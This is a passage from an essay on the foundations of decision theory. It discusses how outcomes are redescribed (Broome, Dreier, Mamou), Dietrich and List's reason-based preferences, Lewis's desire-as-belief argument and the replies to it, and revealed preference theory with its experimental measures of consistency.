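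Her motive is fairness. *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out Broome's own theory of fairness, which for cases like this one has a single principle, that we should treat equal claims equally. The children's claims are equal, and a toss gives them equal chances. So she cares about *how* Ann gets the sweet as well as whether Ann gets it. If "Ann gets it by a fair toss" and "Ben gets it by a fair toss" each have utility 0.6, the toss averages 0.6 and is better than giving the sweet to either child. The sure-thing principle no longer applies, because the toss and the gift to Ann now have different outcomes on heads.

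This description also explains why the mother doesn't toss again after the coin lands heads. Giving Ann the sweet is now worth 0.6 to the mother, and another toss couldn't improve on that.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who is offered a basket of fruit. She takes an apple if the basket holds two, but takes nothing if it holds only one. She would like the last apple, but taking it would be rude.

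Her choices seem to break a condition that Sen calls *property alpha*. If someone chooses an option from a large set, she should still choose it from any smaller set that contains it. The guest chooses an apple when there is a second one in the basket, but refuses the same apple when the second one is gone. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this condition is even more basic than transitivity. If a person breaks it, we can't explain her choices by any fixed set of preferences between pairs of options, so there are no such preferences to test for transitivity.

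We can make her choices consistent by distinguishing "taking an apple and leaving one" from "taking the last apple". She prefers taking an apple and leaving one to taking nothing, but prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple.

Baccelli and Mongin complain that this saves the condition only trivially. On the new description, the options in the smaller basket are no longer among those in the larger one, so property alpha doesn't apply to her choices. They want an account in which the condition, together with her politeness, *implies* that she would leave the last apple. That seems a lot to expect of property alpha, which was meant only to rule out certain combinations of choices, not to explain why anyone takes an apple.

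They have a better complaint about a puzzle from the French economist Allais. He asks us to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Then he asks us to choose between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second. But if *u*(x) is the utility of x million francs, both choices depend on whether 0.11*u*(100) is greater than 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0), so someone who maximises expected utility can't prefer the smaller prize in one choice and the larger in the other.

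A common repair is to add regret, since winning nothing is worse if you have just turned down a certain fortune. Baccelli and Mongin reply that someone prone to regret would also regret taking the certain 100 million if the draw showed that she would have won 500 million. Whether the repair works then depends on how the two regrets balance. So if a motive really moves the person, we have to count it in every outcome where it is relevant, not only in the one that causes trouble.

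### Broome's argument

Hume thought that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have her finger scratched need not be unreasonable. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses "Humean" for anyone who agrees that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean accepts no further rational limits on preferences, while a moderate Humean thinks some *combinations* of preferences are irrational. She thinks preferences about means should fit preferences about ends, and that preferences should be consistent with one another, for example by being transitive. Many decision theorists are moderate Humeans in this sense.

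Broome argues that this position is unstable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems to have rational preferences that are not transitive.
3. We can make them transitive by counting "home" as two outcomes.
4. If we may always split outcomes like this, transitivity forbids nothing.
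5. To prevent this, we must either refuse to split some outcomes or require people to be indifferent between some of the outcomes we have split.
6. A Humean can't accept either restriction, because both imply that some preferences are irrational on their own.
7. So a moderate Humean must become an extreme one, or stop being a Humean.

Step 4 is easy to check. Maurice makes three choices, each between two options. If we include in each option's description the alternative he would turn down by choosing it, we get six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. We can then give utility 1 to the three he chooses and 0 to the three he rejects. This works whatever he chooses, even if he picks by rolling dice.

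Step 5 offers two remedies. Under Broome's *principle of individuation*, we count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under a *requirement of indifference*, we can count them as different whenever we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Both remedies require us to judge Maurice's motive. If it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward, his preferences are consistent. If he told us that he likes staying at home only when the alternative begins with an R, Broome would presumably say that his preferences really are circular.

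### Humean replies

The philosopher James Dreier replies that we need to know what Maurice cares about, but not whether he is right to care about it. We can ask him whether he would rather stay at home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are consistent. If he hadn't noticed that they went in a circle, they are irrational. On this view, even the man who cares about the letter R is consistent, as long as he really cares about it.

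Mamou checks this using the example of a woman called Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but she prefers home to Rome because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she has no special preference about ways of staying at home, so she fails the test Maurice passes.

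Mauricette's apparent inconsistency shows only that we asked her about visiting Rome without specifying what she would turn down to go there. From best to worst, she ranks Rome after turning down the mountains, mountaineering, home, and Rome after turning down home. Mamou objects that a test general enough to cover everyone would require people to examine a great many strange comparisons before they could call themselves rational. But people can have consistent preferences without checking them all, just as they can have consistent beliefs without comparing every pair.

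The strangeness of the comparisons is a more serious problem. Maurice could never choose between mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome, because if the mountains are on offer and he stays at home, he has turned down the mountains. Broome calls preferences between things a person could choose between *practical* preferences, and he concludes only that the moderate Humean can't constrain these. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts, for the sake of argument, a definition common in economics, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given the choice. On that definition, it is hard to see how Maurice could have the preference that Dreier asks about.

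But a Humean doesn't have to define a preference as only a disposition to choose. Someone can wish she had been born in another century, although she could never have chosen it. In the same way, Maurice can imagine a quiet week at home with no one questioning his courage, and like the idea more than a week on a cliff. Dreier's reply works if and only if preferences include attitudes like this one.

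Philip Pettit also thinks decision theory needs outside help to tell outcomes apart. On his view, we should count two outcomes as different when they differ in a property that the person wants or wants to avoid. For example, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who hopes to spend the evening with him. He wants the outing for one of its properties and is put off by another. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much to Dreier's view, since the properties John cares about are also his reasons for preferring one evening to another. I am slightly more favourable, because with Pettit's version we know where to look for the preferences that Dreier's test requires.

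Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory always starts from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything relevant. Maurice can't claim both that "home" describes his options fully and that he cares about looking like a coward. His preferences are irrational if "home" is the full description, but rational if the description includes looking like a coward. In Mamou's view, choosing the description belongs to a separate theory. This keeps the axioms from being empty, but it moves Broome's problem to that theory, and Mamou acknowledges that Humeans might still lose the argument there.

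Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, goes further and accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, because we can always imagine a person whose only goal is to behave in that way. Against Broome's principle of individuation, Schwarz imagines someone who prefers x to y, and would even pay to get x, when reason requires indifference. If we must count x and y as one outcome, we have to say that she goes against her own utilities when she pays, although she is acting exactly in line with her desires. It would be more natural to criticise the desire. That seems right, but it leaves Broome his other remedy, the requirement of indifference, which is itself a criticism of the desire.

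Broome seems to have shown that we can't establish that someone is inconsistent from her choices alone, without knowing something about her motives. He hasn't shown that we need to know which motives are *reasonable*, because it may be enough to ask, as Dreier does, which motives she actually has. The Humean then has to say that the man who cares about the letter R is perfectly rational, which many people will find hard to believe. But anyone willing to say that it could be rational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger has already accepted something harder to believe.

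### Dietrich and List's model

If the axioms depend on motives, it would help to have a theory of how motives produce preferences. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, propose one. A person's *motivational state* is the set of properties that matter to her at the time. Her *weighing relation* ranks combinations of properties. To compare two options, she ignores every property outside her motivational state and compares the combinations that are left. If M is her motivational state, she likes x at least as much as y exactly when

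{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has},

where ≥ means "ranks at least as high as" in her weighing relation. Standard theory treats her basic preferences as fixed. In this model her weighing relation is fixed, and her preferences can change when different properties come to matter.

In their example, a woman is choosing between a chocolate cake, which is sweet but unhealthy, and an oat cake, which is healthy but not sweet. Her weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither.

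| What matters to her | Chocolate cake | Oat cake | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | none | none | neither |
| Sweetness | sweet | none | chocolate |
| Health | none | healthy | oat |
| Both | sweet | healthy | oat |

A person who cares only about sweetness prefers the chocolate cake to the oat cake. Then she falls ill, starts to care about health as well, and switches to the oat cake. She may have known all along that the oat cake was healthier, and she weighs sweetness against health as she always would have.

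Dietrich and List derive the model from two axioms:

*Axiom 1.* If two options have the same properties among those that matter to her, she is indifferent between them.

*Axiom 2.* If more properties come to matter, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two options stays the same.

The woman's switch is compatible with Axiom 2 because the oat cake has the new property. But if she used to prefer the chocolate cake to a stale bun that is neither sweet nor healthy, she must still prefer it. Dietrich and List prove that a person's preferences satisfy both axioms across all her motivational states exactly when a single weighing relation generates them. (The proof assumes that if two motivational states are possible for her, so is the state containing only the properties they share.)

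*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) considers an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Then he starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List answer that he must have started to care about sophisticated food too. This is plausible, but such answers are worryingly easy to give. If we can always add another property, we can protect Axiom 2 from any evidence, just as we could protect transitivity by splitting outcomes.

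Dietrich and List respond to this kind of worry by arguing that their model makes predictions once we add assumptions about what can matter to a person. For example, if at most three properties can matter at once, there are 2³ = 8 combinations, so she can rank options on at most eight levels. However, Schwarz objects in *Dietrich and List on reasons* that they don't explain what makes a property count as mattering. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We would predict the same choice if only the colour of the cup mattered to her. To rule out that explanation, we need to know her reasons already.

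Even so, the model helps with Maurice, because it separates two explanations of his choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow properties that depend on the context as well as on the option. Looking cowardly could be one of these, since staying at home looks cowardly only when the mountains are on offer. Alternatively, different pairs of options may bring different properties to mind. Dietrich and List describe a buyer comparing three cars: a Hummer, which is fast and big; a Beetle, which is fast and green; and a hybrid, which is big and green. Her weighing relation ranks speed above size, size above greenness, and greenness above speed. She prefers the Beetle to the hybrid if she compares them only on speed and size, the hybrid to the Hummer if she compares them only on speed and greenness, and the Hummer to the Beetle if she compares them only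 on size and greenness.

We could find out which explanation fits Maurice by letting him pay a small fee to swap one holiday for another. Suppose he starts with a week at home. On either explanation, he will pay to swap home for the mountains, and then the mountains for Rome. We then offer him home again. If he minds looking like a coward, he should refuse, because he would be staying at home after turning down the mountains. If his attention just shifts from pair to pair, he will pay again and end up where he started, with less money.

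### What is better instead of what is preferred

Broome makes a more radical proposal in *Ethics out of Economics*. He points out that the axioms of decision theory describe the form of a relation, and that we can replace "the person prefers A to B" with "A is better for her than B", or simply "A is better than B". He thinks betterness satisfies the axioms fairly well, though not perfectly, and probably more closely than people's actual preferences do.

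On this reading, Maurice can't make his circular preferences consistent just by caring about something. If staying at home after refusing the mountains really is worse, we should count it as a separate outcome with a lower value. If it isn't, at least one of his preferences doesn't match what is better for him. Similarly, the mother's coin makes the outcome better only if fairness really is good. Broome has to make the judgement about motives that Dreier tried to avoid, but he can make it openly, as part of a theory of what is good.

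We then need a theory of what is good for a person, and we can't get it by measuring preferences. To use the lottery method, we would need to know the odds at which a strawberry and a gamble are *equally good* for a person, and she may be indifferent between them even when one is better for her.

Broome gives an example in which people can't all be right and may all be mistaken. A river is about to flood one side of a valley. It will ruin the farmers there, and those on the other side will grow rich without their competition. The government could prevent the flood with expensive works, which would leave everyone modestly prosperous. But each farmer is optimistic and thinks the river will probably flood the *other* side. To add some numbers, let ruin be worth 0 to a farmer, modest prosperity 0.7 and riches 1. If each farmer thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of escaping, she expects 0.9 without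 the works and 0.7 with them, so everyone opposes the works. But if the chance of a flood on the left is p, the farmers on the left can expect 1 − p without the works, and those on the right can expect p. These add up to 1, so whatever p is, at least one side can expect no more than 0.5 and would be better off with the works.

Economists may worry that separating people's good from their preferences invites paternalism. Broome answers that we can say what is better for people without imposing it on them. He is inclined to think that the government should not build the works, even though building them would be better, because everyone opposes them. In his view, democracy and liberalism are about what should happen, not about what is good.

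The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez also objects, in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, that decision theory can't guide action if it is about betterness, because we can't use the betterness relation in practical reasoning. When Maurice is deciding where to go, he has only his beliefs about which holiday is better, and they may be false. This may not be a serious problem, since we rely on fallible beliefs whenever we act, as when we trust a timetable to catch a train. But a Humean will say that believing the timetable leads us to the station only if we want to go somewhere, and that believing mountaineering is better will lead Maurice to go mountaineering only if he also wants to do what is better.

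## Whether a belief that something is good can replace a desire for it

If a belief about what is better can move Maurice by itself, contrary to the Humean view, a theory of choice could start from people's beliefs about what is good and leave out their desires.

In *Desire as belief* (first published in 1988), David Lewis (1999) defends a version of the Humean view on which "we are moved entirely by desire" and use our beliefs only to work out how to serve it. He imagines that your department is choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean will say that your belief moved you against your desires.

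Lewis replies that some desires are warm, meaning that we look forward to fulfilling them, and others are cold. You have a warm desire for Neiss's company and a cold desire to hire the best philosopher, and either can move you to act. In *Desire as belief II* (1999), he points out that Hume also called some passions "calm".

This reply makes the Humean thesis hard to refute, because it counts whatever moves you as a desire. The anti-Humean does better to grant that you had a cold desire and argue that it came with your belief, since a rational person couldn't think the appointment good without wanting it to the same degree. Lewis set out to prove that this link between belief and desire is inconsistent with decision theory.

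### Jeffrey's formula

Lewis used a version of the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jeffrey took propositions to be the objects of both belief and desire. We can ask how likely it is that Meane will get the job, and also how desirable that would be. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be, and its desirability is the average value of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probability if it is true:

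V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × V(w).

Here V(w) is the value of a world w, and P(w | A) is the probability of w given A. Suppose you think Meane, if hired, has a 70 per cent chance of writing good books and a 30 per cent chance of driving colleagues away. If you value worlds with the first outcome at 0.8 and worlds with the second at 0.2, hiring Meane has a desirability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Suppose you learn that Meane has the job. The formula already used the probabilities you would have in that case, so the desirability is still 0.62, as long as the worlds keep their values. Lewis assumed that this is always so, and Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, call the assumption Invariance.

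### Lewis's proof

Let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. In the simplest version of the anti-Humean view, things are either good or not, and desirability runs from 0 to 1. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that for any rational person and any proposition A,

V(A) = P(A°).

If you are 60 per cent confident that hiring Meane would be good, you should desire it to degree 0.6.

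The thesis has to hold after you learn something as well as before. If you learn A, your confidence that A is good becomes P(A° | A), so your desire for A must take that value too. By Invariance, your desire hasn't changed. It follows that

P(A° | A) = P(A°),

which means that A and A° are independent, so learning that Meane has the job can't affect your confidence that the appointment is good. This might happen to be true of you today. But it must stay true whatever you learn, and Lewis showed that it won't.

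Suppose you think there is an even chance that Meane has the job, an even chance that the appointment would be good, and no connection between the two. The head of department, who knows whether each is true, tells you only that at least one is.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, but would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
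| Not hired, and would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

You rule out the last row and scale up the others equally, as the standard Bayesian rule for learning requires. Your confidence that hiring Meane would be good rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But if Meane has the job, only the first two rows remain, and they are equally likely, so P(A° | A) is still 1/2. The thesis then implies that you should desire the appointment to degree 2/3 now but to degree 1/2 once you learn that it has happened, which violates invariance.

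In another case from Bradley and List's *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009), you learn instead that the answers are *not both* yes, which rules out the first row. Your confidence that the appointment would be good is then 1/3, but it is zero given that Meane has the job.

The thesis can hold only in trivial cases, such as when a person is already certain about A or about its goodness. Requiring only that desire roughly match belief, or be proportional to it, does not help. Hájek and Pettit (2004) observe in *Desire Beyond Belief* that new evidence can make either quantity much larger than the other. Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis than the Bayesian rule.

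### Good if it happens

In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), the philosopher Huw Price replaced the thesis with a conditional one, V(A) = P(A° | A). On this view, you should desire Meane's appointment as much as you would expect it to be good *if it happened*. If you are sure the department would hire Meane only after discovering that Meane had become kinder, the appointment would be evidence of its own goodness, and it seems right for your desire to reflect that. In the table, the conditional probability is 1/2 throughout, so Lewis's proof does not affect Price's version.

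Lewis's answer, as Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reconstructs it, was that Price had changed the subject. Humeans think that beliefs don't settle what a rational person wants. They also think that two rational people could start with the same probabilities, see the same evidence and still want different things. Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Since G is the same for everyone, the two people would have to want the same things. Lewis called this view Desire by Necessity and didn't try to refute it, but he thought it was "not the right form" of anti-Humeanism. (Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, has since proved that it too holds only in trivial cases if we add three further conditions.)

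Campbell thinks Price could let each person have her own G, so that people with the same evidence could still differ. But if one voter's G is about friendship and another's is about scholarship, and no evidence could bring them to agree, their difference looks very much like a difference in what they want.

Campbell also objects to Lewis's proof itself. He argues that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, the probability of A° must equal the probability that something good happens given A. Learning A can't change a probability that is already conditional on A, so A and A° would always be independent, and Lewis would be wrong to spread your confidence over the four rows as he does. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability. Campbell replies that those results are controversial and would in any case give Lewis a different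 argument. That reply is fair, but the table assumes only that Meane could have the job without its being good, and that it could be good without Meane having the job. If "hiring Meane would be good" is not a proposition of that ordinary kind, it is unclear what someone believes when they believe it.

### When "good" changes its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that Lewis kept A° fixed while your probabilities changed. They suggest that what "good" refers to might depend on the speaker's state of mind, as what "here" refers to depends on the speaker's location. When the head of department gives you the hint, which cases count as good could then change in just the way needed to keep your desire and your belief equal.

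Lewis had anticipated this and called it "too easy", since almost any degree of desire matches the probability of *some* proposition. Hájek and Pettit answer that respectable ethical theories do make "good" shift in this way. On one of them, "Hiring Meane would be good" means "I approve of hiring Meane". A familiar objection is that you and I then don't disagree when you call the appointment good and I deny it, because each of us is only reporting an attitude. They reply that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that one of us has gone wrong, so we still have something to discuss.

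A more serious problem for the anti-Humean is that a belief about what you approve of can't replace approval. Such a belief is about your motives, so anyone who starts from it is already relying on desire.

Hájek and Pettit give a better example, the word "right". Many philosophers who judge acts by their consequences think the right act is the one with the most expected good, given what the agent believes. What is right for you then depends on your evidence, even if what is good is the same for everyone. But if you know your own mind, your confidence that an option is right in this sense will usually be near 1 for the best option and near 0 for all the others, even though you may want the second best much more than the worst.

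Hájek and Pettit allow that their replies may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view, since he presumably meant that desires are distinct from beliefs about the world *outside* our desires.

### Two friends overboard

The simple thesis has another fault, unrelated to learning. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing when two friends fall into the water, and both will drown without help. You are, say, 95 per cent certain that saving the first would be good. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so the thesis implies that you should be about 190 per cent certain that saving both would be good, which is impossible.

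You could avoid this by being less than half certain that it would be good to save the first friend. With six friends in the water, you could be at most one-sixth certain. Alternatively, you could deny that saving both is much better than saving one. But if you are 90 per cent sure that saving one would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be, the second rescue adds only about 5 per cent to the desirability of the first. Few people would care so little about saving the second friend.

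The trouble comes from treating confidence that something is good as a measure of how good it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids it by allowing many degrees of goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then a rational person's desire for A is

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A).

Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that each rescue adds 1 to the goodness of the world and 10 per cent sure that neither adds anything. If we count the world in which both friends drown as 0, saving one has an expected goodness of 0.9 and saving both has 1.8.

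Adding degrees of goodness does not by itself answer Lewis, who had a similar proof against a version with many degrees. Broome's equation avoids this proof because, like Price's, it uses goodness *given A*. It is Jeffrey's formula with the worlds grouped by value, as Bradley and Stefánsson show. Broome therefore thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. They disagree about whether a world's value ultimately depends on people's desires, as Humeans think it does.

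### Wanting what you already have

The remaining replies deny Invariance, or deny that it conflicts with the thesis. Bradley and List separate facts from values. If your beliefs about what is valuable are completely independent of your beliefs about the facts, then learning a fact never disturbs the independence that Lewis's proof relies on. The head of department's hint disturbed that independence only because it mixed a fact with a value. If your beliefs about facts and values are connected, they argue, we should expect learning A to change how good you think A is, so Invariance is no longer plausible.

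However, the separation works best for complete descriptions of the facts, because whether it would be good to hire Meane depends partly on facts such as how Meane treats students. Someone who kept facts and values entirely separate could also never learn anything about values from a fact, including the fact that a wiser friend disagrees with her.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance outright. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome the *news* of A would be, compared with what you expect already. A tautology such as "Either I will survive today or I won't" is no news at all, so its desirability stays at zero. Since one of the two must happen,

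P(survive) × V(survive) + P(die) × V(die) = 0.

If surviving is worth 100 more to you than dying and your chances are even, the news that you will survive is worth 50 and the news that you won't is worth −50. If you are already 99 per cent sure of surviving, those values are 1 and −99. If you are certain, the news that you will survive is worth nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates argues that nobody desires what he already has.

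Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a fully described world includes the truth about what is good in it. He highly values the case in which pain is the only good and we are all about to be in everlasting agony, because he judges it by the standard built into it, though he gives it almost no chance of being true. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that each world would then have to include the truth about its own goodness, with that truth counted as part of the world being evaluated. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having a view on whether it would be good *for rain to be good*.

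Their point about news is correct, but it doesn't save the simple thesis if "good" has its ordinary meaning. As you grow surer that you will survive, news of your survival becomes less welcome. The thesis then implies that you should become less confident that surviving is good, which nobody believes. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that, for their purposes, the content of claims about goodness must shift as you learn things, much as Hájek and Pettit suggested. They add that only the zero point of the scale moves, to match what you currently expect, and that the ranking of worlds can stay the same.

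If V measures how good A would be, and worlds have fixed values, then Invariance holds and Lewis's proof succeeds against the simple thesis. If V instead measures how welcome the news of A would be, Invariance fails, but "good" then has to mean something like "better than I expected".

Another way to deny Invariance is to adopt causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it is merely evidence for. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, think an anti-Humean could escape Lewis's argument this way. Suppose an open box contains $1,000, and a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take just the closed box. Your choice can't change what is in the boxes, so if you think there is an even chance that the million is there, taking both has a causal value of $501,000.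 But if you learn that you will take both, you will conclude that the closed box is almost certainly empty, and the value drops to little more than $1,000. This escape doesn't help with the two friends in the water, because saving both would still bring about roughly twice as much good as saving one.

### Moral belief and the vote for Meane

Lewis's proof applies beyond morality. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that A° could equally mean that A would satisfy your own considered desires. The four rows of the table and the contradiction would be the same, but nobody would conclude that your considered desires have nothing to do with what you want. The proof rules out equating the strength of a desire with the unconditional probability of a fixed proposition. Moral beliefs could still produce desires in other ways, such as the one Broome describes.

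The desire-as-belief thesis is also a claim about *rational* people. Even if it were true, someone could believe that she ought to help an old woman across the road and feel no inclination to do it. She would be irrational, but her belief could still be sincere. Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. Hájek and Pettit read Hume as denying even that. Harsanyi's milder revision, on which reason can suggest ends but our drives must make them attractive, doesn't depend on whether Lewis's proof succeeds.

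In decision theory, we can therefore use beliefs about goodness where we would usually use desires. In the example of Meane's appointment, we took the values 0.8 and 0.2 from your desires. We could have taken them from your beliefs about how good each result would be, and the value of the appointment would still have been 0.62. If you want what you believe to be good, it makes no difference which we use. But if you think hiring Meane would be better and don't care, the calculation based on your beliefs may be good advice about how to vote, though it will poorly predict what you do.

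## What choices reveal

We can look at what someone has done before to predict what she will do, without asking what she believes to be good. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on this kind of evidence. Economists usually explained purchases by assuming that shoppers maximise utility, which nobody could observe. Samuelson's method needs only prices and purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought.

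### Two baskets, two weeks

Suppose a woman buys coffee and cake at the same café every week, and the prices change.

| | 4 coffees and 2 cakes | 2 coffees and 5 cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (coffee €2, cake €1) | €10, bought | €9 |
| Week 2 (coffee €1, cake €2) | €8 | €12, bought |

In week 1 the shopper bought the first basket when the second would have cost €1 less, so she seems to prefer the first. In week 2 she bought the second basket when the first would have cost €4 less, so she seems to prefer the second. If she always likes having more coffee and cake, no fixed ranking of the baskets fits both purchases.

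Samuelson's *weak axiom of revealed preference* rules this out. If she buys one basket when she could afford a second, she must never buy the second when she could afford the first. Later economists extended the axiom to longer chains of choices, because three baskets can form a circle, like Maurice's holidays, even if no two of them conflict. The version most used today, the *generalised axiom*, also allows for ties between baskets.

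In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some utility function, increasing in every good, makes each purchase the best she could afford. To find it, we look for a utility *u* for each basket and a positive number λ for each week (roughly, what an extra euro was worth to her that week), such that for any two weeks i and j,

uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of basket i in week j − cost of basket j in week j).

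For the woman in the café, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −4λ₂. Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist. When such utilities do exist, they only rank the baskets, and the gaps between them have no meaning, unlike the gaps between utilities derived from lotteries.

A single slip can break the axiom, so economists also score how badly a person breaks it. Afriat suggested shrinking all her budgets by the same percentage until the contradictions disappear. If the woman had had less than €9 in week 1, she couldn't have afforded the second basket, so buying the first wouldn't have shown that she preferred it to the second. Her budgets must therefore be cut by just over 10 per cent, which gives her a score of 0.9. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. We can think of the missing 10 per cent as waste, because if she prefers the second basket, she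 spent €10 in week 1 on something she liked less than what she could have had for €9.

### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a red and a blue account by picking a spot on a line. Only one account would count, and each had an equal chance of being chosen. One line might allow 100 points in red, 50 in blue, or about 33 in each. Putting everything in red then gives the highest average, but half the time it pays nothing. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant €0.25 per point.

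The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though 50 rounds gave those participants more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones.

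Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth. Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. This is only a correlation, and the main estimate comes from just 517 households. People with more wealth may have had more practice at this kind of decision. But the estimate hardly changed when the researchers accounted for income from earlier years, which counts against past income as an explanation for the correlation.

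A person can score high and still make bad decisions. Someone who puts all her points in the blue account every time scores a perfect 1, because she acts as if only blue points mattered. But on the line above, she could have had 100 points in red instead of 50 in blue, with the same chance of being paid. To catch this, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and scored the combined list. The average score fell to 0.733.

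A low score has several possible explanations too. Some participants may have clicked in the wrong place or used a rule of thumb. Others may have judged each gamble against a standard that shifted during the experiment. Their preferences could be consistent if we included that standard in the description of the outcomes, as we did with Maurice's fear of looking like a coward.

### The wrong medicine

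Even consistent choices reveal preferences only if we know what the person believes. Harsanyi imagines a man, Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B would be useless, but Ron thinks B is best and asks for it. From his choice alone, we couldn't tell whether he wants to recover but is wrong about the medicines, or knows the facts and prefers to stay ill. Harsanyi says that Ron's actual preference is for B, but that his informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and fully used it, is for A.

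We could learn more by watching other choices. Suppose we offer Ron €100 if he correctly names the medicine that works better against his pneumonia, and he names B. He presumably believes B works better, but to infer this we have to assume that he wants the €100 and is trying to win it. We can infer beliefs from choices if we know something about preferences, and preferences if we know something about beliefs, but we can't infer both from choices alone.

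### Is a preference more than a pattern of choice?

Some economists think there is nothing to discover behind the pattern of a person's choices. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". They held that only choices should count as evidence in economics, and that two theories predicting the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this a form of behaviourism, on which preferences are just a way of describing behaviour. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real states of mind that help explain behaviour.

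They argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists believed in the Higgs boson before anyone had detected it. Similarly, an economist can treat choices as evidence of preferences without thinking that preferences *are* choices, and can use other evidence when it becomes available. This seems right to me, and it lets us say that Ron wanted to get well and picked the wrong pill.

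Hausman defends a more specific version of mentalism in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), on which a preference ranks alternatives by everything the person thinks relevant to the choice. If someone would enjoy an evening at home but goes out because she promised to, her ranking already includes the promise, so she prefers to go out. He objects that people have preferences they could never reveal by choosing. In a game, my best move may depend on how I rank outcomes that only my opponent can bring about. We also explain someone's vote by who she wants to win, although she doesn't choose the winner.

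Guala takes a position between the two camps in *Preferences: neither behavioural nor mental* (2019). He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many causes. Glass and ice, for example, are both fragile, but for different physical reasons. Similarly, a person, a committee and a robot might all be disposed to choose the cheaper supplier, even though the committee has no mind of its own. Guala thinks this explains why economists are reluctant to say what preferences are. Hausman, by contrast, accepts that his own account covers only human preferences. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Angner replies to Hausman that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preferences.

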